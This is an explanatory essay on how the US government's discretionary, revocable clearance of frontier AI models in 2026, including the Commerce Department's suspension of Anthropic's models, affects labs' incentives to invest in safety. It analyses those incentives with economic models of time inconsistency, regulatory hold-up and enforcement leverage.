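# How revocable, discretionary licensing changes frontier AI labs' incentives to invest in safety

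## What is revocable discretionary licensing, and how did it reach the AI labs?

Under revocable discretionary licensing, officials decide case by case whether a firm may sell a product, without binding published criteria, and can later withdraw permission. The United States has treated its most capable AI models in roughly this way since June 2026. The system affects frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop AI models at or near the limit of current capability. It changes what a lab can expect in return for careful work, because a lab that neglects safety may lose its permission, but so may a careful one if officials change their minds for some other reason.

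Under a statutory licence, by contrast, a legislature sets out in law what an applicant has to show. The licence runs for a stated term, the regulator can withdraw it only on grounds that the law lists, and the holder can appeal. An applicant can therefore predict, at least roughly, what will win approval and what will forfeit it. Statutory regulators use judgement too, so the difference is partly one of degree, but under a discretionary system a firm has little to guide it except officials' past decisions.

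A government can run such a system without a law requiring licences if firms expect trouble for releasing a product before officials have agreed to it. The American case needs some explanation because AI labs there don't formally need permission to release a model.

### The government's acts, June to November 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws, and had opened it only to selected companies and agencies. The order called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and help officials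 choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified benchmark of their abilities in cyber operations. Section 3(c) rules out reading the framework as a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and under a later clause the order creates no right enforceable in court. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the order as "stopping short of formal licensing" and noted that it left "covered frontier model" undefined.

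Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by another route. Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for vetted cyber defenders. On the evening of 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that, "until further notice", it needed an individual licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

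Lutnick restored permission in stages. On 26 June he allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of organisations and to Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept Fable 5 restricted. He reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirement "should circumstances change", and to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

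Lutnick repeated the reservation in the 30 June letter and widened it. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, quotes the final paragraph, which says Commerce may reconsider and may reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The second condition was missing four days earlier. Spencer Fane noted that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed, and found in the letter no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic published its own list of undertakings the same day in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), including early government access to new models, quick warnings about newly found weaknesses and dedicated computing power for government testing. Commerce would judge whether falling short on one of those counts as a breach.

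OpenAI's experience in the same weeks was less dramatic and is perhaps the better example. On 26 June the company launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. In Adam Conner's account of these events, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), officials needed strikingly little law to delay the broad release for nearly two weeks.

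The framework was ready by the start of August, and White House staff went through it with selected companies on 4 August. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day and based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models (those that developers keep on their own servers) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It doesn't cover open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

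Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that even the companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the final text, and that a month later they were working largely from memory. One of its sources paraphrased the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the document on 1 September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 30 October that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the reply. One entry is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI labs, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify partners cleared for pre-release access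 to a covered model. These messages are good evidence that officials kept clearing partners case by case all summer. But they concern early access for partners, so they do not by themselves prove that a lab needs approval for a public launch.

Conner concludes that no single step created a licensing regime "but together they amount to one". He returned to the subject in October in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), but still could not establish which models the framework covers or who has seen it. His case for calling this licensing rests on a short record of one order with penalties attached and one request that OpenAI honoured. The case is persuasive because a remark from the official in charge of export controls makes the voluntary procedure hard to distinguish from a compulsory one. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the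 Bureau of Industry and Security at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the labs are now aware that if they stray from the path in the June order, his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread (S&P Global, 2026).

### The legal instrument, and why lawyers dispute its use

Lutnick sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce power over exports of civilian technology that also has military uses, and the Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. The government ordinarily makes a new rule by publishing a draft and taking comments. With an "is informed" letter, the bureau privately tells one company that it must get a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement takes effect immediately.

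Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly before 2026, mostly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the June letter was new in its breadth, because it closed a previously unrestricted product to every foreign national. The letter reached foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as exporting it to that person's home country.

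The dispute is mainly over the meaning of "release". A user sends a question to a model over the internet and gets an answer back, but never sees the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that calling this a release stretches the word considerably. The bureau itself explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to a technology does not count as release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The essay also finds the regulation Lutnick cited an odd fit for the letter. The regulation covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners and did not explain which military-intelligence use he had in mind.

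Commerce could reply that access to a model may transfer much of its technology, because a foreign lab can ask the model enormous numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, a practice known as distillation. It could also argue that some of the answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and outputs that helped someone build cyberattack tools might fit that definition. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework "facially plausible" for reasons like these. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export jurisdiction to remote access, because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American software over the internet.

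A firm named Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The legal doubt offers labs limited comfort, because the order took effect within hours and a lawsuit takes months or years. A lab could win its case too late to save the launch.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences, but Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter needs no formal sign-off from them, and that this one had gone through no interagency review. He said that assessing the model's risks was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Four House members from both parties had already asked, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), whether the department had followed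 the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires for new controls on emerging technology. They also asked what criteria officials would use to restore access and who would decide, all of which would already be settled under a statutory licence.

The legal basis for the August framework is even harder to examine. When asked for records of its legal authority, the government pointed to a draft executive order of 24 May, which it also withheld.

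### The administration's reasons and its critics' objections

The administration presents the June order as a last resort. Researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated the problem. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Fox Business). Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

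There is a case for discretion in general, as well as for this one decision. Officials who can act within hours can stop a harm that a published rule would reach too late, and a threshold written for one generation of models may miss what is dangerous in the next. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The government defends the secrecy on the grounds that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security and that the lists of trusted partners come from the labs' confidential customer lists.

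Anthropic called the order disproportionate. It said that the weakness was narrow and that, in its own tests, several less capable models already on the market could produce the same results. Anthropic had the most to lose, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter that called the threat overstated. Anthropic reported that it trained a new filter during the suspension, and that CAISI's researchers then tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards already deserved that description, another lab cannot easily tell from this episode how much stronger its own would have to be.

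Some critics suspect that the standard was not purely technical. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and according to Rozenshtein the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. This does not establish a political motive, and Conner, one of the harshest critics, allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But officials published neither criteria nor evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order reflected a safety judgement or a grudge. A lab trying to protect its permission therefore has reason both to address officials' safety concerns and to avoid antagonising them.

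The administration's opponents are not the only ones objecting. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed his own request for the framework and called such decisions "textbook public records", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the volatility as bad for investors and no win for security. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay for such a power, together with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Much of the dispute is therefore about those protections.

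### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a lab commits, and the delay it accepts, to make its models less likely to cause harm. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It also set a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch for its classifiers, the small AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. As a result, the classifiers also blocked many harmless requests, which annoys customers. That loss of quality counts as safety investment, just as salaries do. After the order, the company trained the additional filter, which flags even more harmless work in routine coding.

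A lab can recover some of these costs but not others. A sunk cost is spending that a firm cannot recover if its plans or the rules change. The computing power used to train a filter for Fable 5 is sunk, and if the government withdraws the model for good, a filter tuned to it may be worth very little. Sales lost during a delay are also sunk. Other commitments are largely recoverable. A lab can move an engineer back from the safeguards team, reassign computing power it has reserved but not yet used, and narrow a safety margin again by changing a setting. Most projects involve both kinds of cost. For example, a research group's past salaries are sunk, but its members and much of what they have learned remain useful for the next model.

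Safety work also differs in how visible it is to a regulator, meaning how easily officials can check it before they decide. The new filter is highly visible, because Anthropic could report that the filter stopped the technique in question in over 99% of cases, and CAISI could test it within the 18 days that the controls lasted. Long-term alignment research, which tries to make sure that AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend even when nobody is watching, is less visible. Its results may take years to appear, and an official with 30 days and a benchmark can't easily tell a serious programme from a superficial one.

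The visibility of safety work is not a measure of its value. A filter against a known misuse may prevent real attacks, and some alignment research will lead nowhere. Some spending is also hard to classify as safety investment. Anthropic promised the government dedicated teams to work on "shared government priorities". Such a team might make models safer or might mainly keep the regulator content, and the spending would look the same in the accounts.

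## Why is it hard for a government to promise that it will not revoke?

A lab deciding whether to pay for a filter, a delay or a research team has to predict what officials will do after it has spent the money. An official may sincerely promise to leave a safe model on the market and still have good reason to break that promise a year later. Economists call this time inconsistency. The best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out once others have acted on it.

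### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found that a government that always chooses whatever is best from that moment on, even one that understands the economy and has agreed, fixed aims, does worse than one that follows a well-chosen rule. This is because people decide what to do today partly by predicting what the government will do later.

Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is patents. Once someone has invented a product, society gains most by letting everybody copy it. A government that decided each case afresh would therefore refuse every patent, and inventors who expected this would have little reason to invent. When Kydland and Prescott wrote, some people wanted to tax away oil companies' "excessive" profits, arguing that the tax could not affect decisions already made. Kydland and Prescott agreed, but they suspected that companies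 were already holding back from developing new sources of oil because they expected price controls.

The mathematics needs only two periods. In each one the government chooses a policy (π₁, then π₂) and firms choose an action (x₁, then x₂), and S measures how well society does overall. By the second period x₁ is fixed, so a government with discretion ignores it when choosing π₂. A government that could bind itself in advance would also take the following term into account:

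(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor is how much firms change their early action when they expect a different later policy. The second is the value of that change to society, both directly and through its effect on what firms do later. For a lab, x₁ could be this year's safety investment and π₂ next year's decision about its permission. Discretion does damage unless one of the factors is zero, meaning that labs ignore future policy or that their early investment makes no difference.

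Kydland and Prescott stressed that the officials in this argument need not be "stupid or evil". In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) considered the surprising part of their result to be that the problem can arise without a greedy ruler or citizens with conflicting goals. Some critics of the June order suspect that a grudge against Anthropic motivated it. If they are right, replacing the officials would help, but fair-minded successors would still be tempted to change the terms after a lab had invested.

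### How a regulator can hold up a lab

Hold-up means demanding better terms from a party after it has sunk its costs. *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process* (Blackman and Zeckhauser, 1992) gives the example of a power company deciding whether to build a plant. The plant costs 700, and each unit of output costs another 10. If the regulator sets a price that just covers all costs, the company breaks even and consumers gain 3,313. Once the plant is built, the regulator can cut the price to 10, in which case consumers gain 4,050 and the company loses its 700. Even a regulator who cares equally about both sides prefers the cut, because the net gain is 3,350, slightly more than 3,313. The company does not build the plant because it expects the regulator to cut the price.

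A similar game shows the problem for a lab. Suppose a lab can spend 100 on safety work for a new model and expects to earn 250 from the model if the government doesn't revoke its permission. If the government keeps its word, it gains 50 from having a safer model on the market. But once the lab has spent the 100, the government can threaten to revoke and extract concessions worth 180, which leaves the lab with 70. The lab accepts because it can't recover the 100, and 70 is better than nothing.

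| What happens | Lab's net gain | Government's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lab does not invest | 0 | 0 |
| Lab invests, government keeps its word | 150 | 50 |
| Lab invests, government extracts concessions | −30 | 180 |

The lab expects the government to revoke, because revoking would give the government 180 instead of 50. The lab would then lose 30, so it doesn't invest, and both sides get nothing. With a promise that the government could not break, the lab would have got 150 and the government 50, so the freedom to revoke leaves the government 50 worse off.

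Some of what happened in June resembles this game. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that its own staff, private testers, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US government had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards before launch. It had also begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, which it said had "real costs" with customers. Anthropic had already borne much of this expense when Commerce restricted the models, and it gave further undertakings before the restrictions were lifted. An honest regulator who discovered a serious weakness after launch might have done the same, so the sequence alone does not prove a hold-up, but a lab planning its next model has to allow for both possibilities.

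### What changes when the game is repeated

Governments do often keep their word, and one reason is that they will want something from the same firms again. Suppose that the lab game is played round after round, and that after a single breach labs never invest again. A government that always keeps its word gets 50 in every round. Let d be its discount factor, the value it puts today on a gain of 1 in the next round. The whole stream is then worth

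50 + 50d + 50d² + … = 50/(1 − d)

Breaking its promise gives the government 180 at once and nothing afterwards, while keeping it is worth 50/(1 − d). The government therefore keeps its promise only if d is at least 0.72.

An official's d depends on both patience and the chance of still being in office when the labs respond. Suppose an official values next year's gains at 95% of this year's and has a one-in-four chance of leaving within the year. If each round lasts a year, d is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, which is just too low. The concessions would come during this official's time in office, but much of the lost investment would come during a successor's. Blackman and Zeckhauser pointed out that regulators' terms are much shorter than the lives of many investments they oversee, and that uncertainty about a future regulator's preferences makes the problem worse.

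Staff turnover also weakens a promise when its terms are private, because the people who negotiated it may leave and their successors may not know the terms or feel bound by them. Published commitments can disappear too. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety information with the government, and his successor rescinded it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, cites this as an example of how political change unsettles safety policy. The problem is worse when an official's departure date is known. In the last round, the official has no future investment to protect and will extract what they can from the labs. Labs foresee this and don't invest in that round. The official then has no reason for restraint in the round before, so labs don't invest then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

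Economists first worked out this kind of reasoning for utilities. *Trigger Price Regulation* (Salant and Woroch, 1992) models a regulator that repeatedly sets a price ceiling and a firm that repeatedly decides how much to invest. If the arrangement breaks down, the regulator cuts the price until it covers only operating cost and the firm cuts back investment. The prospect of this keeps both to the arrangement. The outcome comes close to what an ideal planner would choose, provided that interest rates are low enough and capital wears out fast enough. A low interest rate corresponds to a high d. Fast wear matters because, if a plant lasts 40 years, the regulator can take a great deal from the firm before it needs the firm to build another.

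That second condition is encouraging for AI because a filter tuned to one model may be worth little for the next, so the government soon needs labs to invest again. If rounds in the lab game came every six months with the same payoffs, the official above would have a d of about 0.84 per round, well above the threshold.

Gilbert and Newbery (1994), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions*, added demand that varies at random and compared regulators under constitutions that protect the firm to different degrees. They found that a guaranteed adequate return on prudent investment sustains efficient investment in a wider range of circumstances. The lab game shows why. If a rule limited the concessions to 160, a lab would still lose 10 from a breach, so it would not invest if the game were played only once. But the government would gain less by cheating, and the d it needed would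 fall from 0.72 to 0.69. Reputation and even incomplete legal protection can therefore support each other.

Levine and Rickman (2003), in *Price Regulation, Investment and the Commitment Problem*, were sceptical of these results. They objected that the length of the punishment is arbitrary, that the same reasoning supports infinitely many different outcomes, and that both sides would want to renegotiate after a breach. The length of the punishment matters a good deal in the lab game. If labs stop investing for three rounds and then forgive, the government needs a d of about 0.93 to keep its promise. If they forgive after two, no amount of patience is enough, because the government gains 130 from the breach and loses at most 100 afterwards.

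Labs would have strong reasons to forgive quickly, since they lose 150 for every round they sit out. Anthropic put both models back into service the day after the controls ended, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) quotes its public thanks to "everyone who worked with us". That doesn't look like the start of a long boycott, although returning a finished model to the market is a much easier decision than funding the next safety programme.

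### When the government cannot carry out its threat

The discussion so far has assumed a government that is too willing to revoke, but a government may also be unable to bring itself to revoke when it should. Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. The government can announce that it will never pay for flood protection, but people know that it will protect them if enough of them build there. So they build, and the Army Corps of Engineers later puts up the dams and levees. Bank supervision raises the same difficulty, because a government that has sworn never to rescue a bank may find the collapse worse than the rescue. *Time Consistency*, a primer from Money and Banking, uses bank regulation as one of its three main examples.

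For AI, suppose that a lab skips safety work that would cost it 100 and releases its model. The government faces an expected loss of 60 if it leaves the model on the market, but it would lose 90 by withdrawing it, because withdrawal would disrupt users, annoy allies and deprive agencies of a tool. It therefore leaves the model on the market, and a lab that expects this saves its 100. The loss from withdrawal also grows as more people come to depend on the model. Reputation can help here too, since a government that expects to deal with many labs may accept a loss now so that the next lab takes it seriously. Short terms of office weaken that motive, just as they weaken a government's restraint in revoking licenses.

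Fixing one of these failures can worsen the other. Blackman and Zeckhauser found that when a regulator can't commit to keeping her promises, consumers do better if she favours the industry, because the firm then trusts her enough to build. Levine and Rickman proposed delegating decisions to an independent regulator with known pro-industry views, because a government can commit to a person more easily than to a policy. In the lab game, an official who gave the lab's profit three-quarters as much weight as the government's own gain would keep the promise even if the game were played only once. But that official would be slower to withdraw a dangerous model, because the official would also weigh the lab's losses.

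The June suspension lasted 18 days, and people can reasonably disagree about which failure, if either, it illustrates. The government's supporters can say that the threat worked, and that the suspension was short because Anthropic responded quickly. In a letter of 26 June quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had produced "significant progress". The company then had a new filter against the reported technique, and Lutnick lifted the controls.

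The other view is that the government could not have kept the controls in place much longer. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Its investors also stood to lose. Fortune (2026) reported during the suspension that Amazon owed more than half of its record profits in the previous quarter to Anthropic. Asianet Newsable reported that the ban revived European calls for "sovereign AI", systems that do not depend on foreign suppliers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models.

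The order in which access returned fits this second view fairly well. About 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access first, and their loss of access was especially awkward for a government worried about cyberattacks. But they were vetted defenders and probably among the users least likely to misuse the model, so a cautious regulator might have started with them anyway. The government's own testers also praised the old safeguards, which makes it less likely that the filter alone changed officials' minds.

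The evidence does not settle whether the threat worked or the government gave way, partly because Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce". A lab that thinks the threat worked will expect to have to fix problems quickly next time, while one that thinks the government gave way may try to make itself harder to suspend. Even a government that cannot sustain a permanent ban may be able to impose another 18-day suspension, which is expensive during a launch.

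### How well the model fits AI

The regulator in the utility models sets prices. The US government does not set the price of AI, but it can still take much of a model's value in other ways. It can ask for control over access, as when OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at first to organisations the government had vetted. It can press a lab to change what a model will do. For example, Free Press Journal reported that Fable 5's new filter diverts blocked requests to another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government can also demand uses that a lab has ruled out. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* traces the rupture between Anthropic and the government to the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

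Political goodwill is the hardest concession to document. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were using the law against a company they disliked. Other labs that share this suspicion may offer goodwill before anyone asks for it.

Concessions of this kind weaken the repeated game because they are harder to judge than a price cut. A court or an investor can compare a price with cost, but a lab and an official may honestly disagree about whether a request for early access is a safety measure or a breach of an understanding, and labs cannot respond to a breach they do not recognise. Some requests also benefit the public. Government testers may find dangerous weaknesses, for instance, so not everything a lab gives up is extraction.

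Competition makes a joint response still less likely. Salant and Woroch modelled one firm facing one regulator, so a regulator that broke its promise hurt the same firm whose investment it needed. When the government suspends one lab's model, rival labs may gain customers. They may also conclude that the lab brought the trouble on itself and keep investing as before, in which case the government loses little by breaking its promise.

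The government's need for future investment still restrains it. Blackman and Zeckhauser considered this need historically the most important force keeping regulators to their promises, and American officials clearly want the next generation of models for cyber defence. They would notice the lack of a capable model or a filter that they could test, but they might not notice for years if a lab cut its long-term alignment research. Levine and Rickman studied a regulator who sees a firm's total costs but cannot tell whether it has invested, and found that without some form of commitment the firm invests too little. Governments have the same difficulty observing much of a lab's less visible safety work, so their concern for their reputation protects this work least.

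## When does the threat of revocation make a firm invest in safety?

Suppose a government can credibly commit to withdrawing dangerous models and leaving safe ones alone. The threat of revocation then gives labs a strong reason to invest in safety. A lab earns nothing from a withdrawn model, so it can lose far more than most regulators could collect in fines. Officials can also act before anyone is harmed, whereas courts award damages only afterwards. If the threat works, the government never has to carry it out. Each lab also knows its own models best and can look for the cheapest way to make them safe.

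### How much a lab would pay to keep its permission

Let L be what a lab loses if the government withdraws its permission. Let q0 be the chance of withdrawal if the lab does no safety work, and q1 the chance if it does. Without the work, the lab expects to lose q0 × L. With the work, it pays the cost C and still expects to lose q1 × L. The work therefore pays for itself if C + q1 × L is less than q0 × L, which is the same as

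C < (q0 − q1) × L

If losing its license would cost a lab $4 billion, and safety work cuts the chance of that from 30% to 10%, the lab will spend up to $800 million on the work. If a harsher but more arbitrary regulator takes over, the chances might become 50% without the work and 45% with it. The lab is now more likely to lose its license whatever it does, yet it will spend only up to $200 million on safety.

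The incentive to invest in safety depends on the gap between a careless lab's chance of having its model withdrawn and a careful lab's, not on how high those chances are. A lenient regulator who withdrew 5% of careless labs' models and none of careful labs' would also get $200 million of safety work, with far fewer withdrawals. A larger threatened loss can make up for a small gap, but the arbitrary regulator would have to threaten a loss of $16 billion to get the original $800 million of safety work.

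The condition leaves out other reasons for safety work, such as keeping customers' trust, so a lab may spend more than the condition implies. It also assumes that the lab does either all of the work or none of it. If a lab can choose how much to do, it keeps spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

Labs have to guess both chances, and the events of June support very different guesses. Anthropic returned to the market quickly with a new filter, which suggests that fixing a known weakness makes a large difference, but its testing before launch had not prevented the suspension.

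### How closer scrutiny makes modest penalties work

Economists studying pollution control in the 1980s noticed that firms obeyed the rules more often than the fines seemed to justify. Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988. A regulator can group firms by their record and watch past offenders much more closely, and those offenders will then obey partly to leave the closely watched group. This effect is called enforcement leverage.

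Cason and Gangadharan (2006) turned Harrington's theory into a laboratory game in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In the version that tests leverage, obeying the rules costs a player 200 per round. Inspectors check players in a lightly watched group 20% of the time and fine violators 50. They check players in a closely watched group 50% of the time and fine violators 300. A violator caught in the first group moves to the second, and a player found obeying the rules in the second group has a 90% chance of moving back. After each round, the game has a 90% chance of continuing.

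A player in the closely watched group who violates the rules expects to pay a fine of 150, which is 50 less than the cost of obeying. But obeying also brings a 45% chance of returning to the lightly watched group, where the player can expect to save about 277 over the rest of the game. Allowing for the chance that the game ends first, that prospect is worth about 112 today. The player does better to obey because this is more than the extra 50 that obeying costs.

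This works only if good behaviour reliably leads back to lighter treatment. If the chance of moving back falls from 90% to 10%, the same player does better by breaking the rules permanently. Anthropic faces the threat of renewed controls, which puts it in something like the closely watched group. But officials have published nothing about how a lab could leave that group, so their leverage gives Anthropic less reason to behave well than the theory suggests.

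Leverage also does little to deter firms that regulators watch only lightly. A player in that group who faces these costs does best to break the rules until an inspector notices. That may be tolerable for small releases of a pollutant, but it is a more serious weakness if a single lapse by an AI lab could do great harm.

The 114 students who played the game behaved roughly as the theory predicts, though less sharply. It predicts that they would never obey in the lightly watched group and always obey in the other, and they obeyed 11% and 63% of the time. Harrington also assumed that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's results don't necessarily hold without those assumptions. Officials probably know much less about a lab's costs than about the price of a smokestack filter.

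Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* (1999) offers a rival explanation for the high compliance, in which a regulator tolerates violations in some matters to win more compliance in others. A discretionary AI regulator could easily do the same, for instance by overlooking a weak safeguard in return for early access to the next model. Whether such a deal improved safety would depend on what the officials wanted.

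### Evidence from American air pollution

The best measurements of leverage come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which designates the worst and most persistent polluters as "high priority violators". They face more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for fixing their problems. A Texas oil refinery, for example, received this status in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. When it had another small release the next year, it was fined twice as much as for similar earlier releases. The refinery returned to ordinary treatment in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

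Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of this escalation system using quarterly data on 107,705 plants in seven industries from 2007 to 2013. High priority violators invested in pollution control in 17.5% of quarters, and other violators in 4.9%. This difference doesn't show that high priority status caused the investment, because the worst violators also had more to fix.

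The economists therefore built a model in which each plant weighs the cost of investing against the inspections, fines and official attention it can expect if it doesn't. They worked out which costs best explained what the plants had done, and then simulated how the same plants would behave under other systems of fines.

| Simulated policy | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
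|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Equal fines for all violators, total fines unchanged | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Equal fines for all violators, pollution unchanged | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| Existing escalation, with fines for high priority violators doubled | $360 | $1.48 million |

If penalties did not escalate with a plant's record, pollution damage would rise by 164%, or the EPA would have to collect 519% more in fines to prevent the increase. But doubling the highest fines would cut damage by only about 3%. Making penalties harsher adds little once they depend strongly on a plant's record.

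These results come from simulations. Blundell and colleagues could observe only large investments, which they inferred mainly from regulators' records. They also assumed that plants judge correctly how the regulator will treat them. That assumption is plausible for a factory that has dealt with the same agency for decades, but much less so for a lab whose regulator began work in June and keeps its rules secret.

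Regulators can extend escalation from a single plant to everything a firm owns. Texas does this for water pollution and hazardous waste by scoring each plant and its owner. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) used records of 7,379 plants to simulate an increase in inspections. It estimated that, for firms with several plants, targeting the extra inspections based on each plant's record would reduce the social cost of pollution by 55% compared with inspecting at random. Targeting them based on the owner's whole record would reduce it by 76%, with most of the benefit coming from the threat to the owner's other plants.

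An AI regulator could likewise make a lab's next release depend on how it handled the last one, which would raise L well above the value of a single model. But a firm can protect its record only if it knows what counts against it. Texas updates its scores by a clearly defined formula, and the simulated regulator commits publicly to its inspection policy.

The regulator also has to act on the violations it finds. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a campaign group, found that 697 facilities in the EPA's database in January had high priority air violations more than 34 months old. Only 12% of facilities with air violations had faced any enforcement action in the previous year. Monitoring gives a firm little reason to change if it expects no consequences.

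For AI, leverage may be valuable mainly because officials need not use revocation for every fault. They could respond to a first lapse by requiring longer testing before the next release, and withdraw a model only if the lab then failed to improve. Careful labs would seldom reach that last stage, so the gap between q0 and q1 would be wide. The government skipped those steps in the June suspension, unless its earlier request to Anthropic counts as one.

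### Safety work to head off a law

Firms sometimes act before a regulator has any formal power over them. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled polluters that clean up voluntarily so that citizens won't find it worthwhile to campaign for a law. They also found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when membership of conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation, rose. The measure is imperfect because members may also press companies directly as customers or neighbours.

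The public may get less safety from firms' voluntary measures than from the law it gives up in exchange. Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 100, but winning it would take a campaign costing 40. If firms volunteer measures worth slightly more than 60, the law would add less than 40, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The public gets about 60 instead of 100, but it is no worse off overall because it saves the cost of the campaign. The firms escape the stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found conditions in which this outcome leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off.

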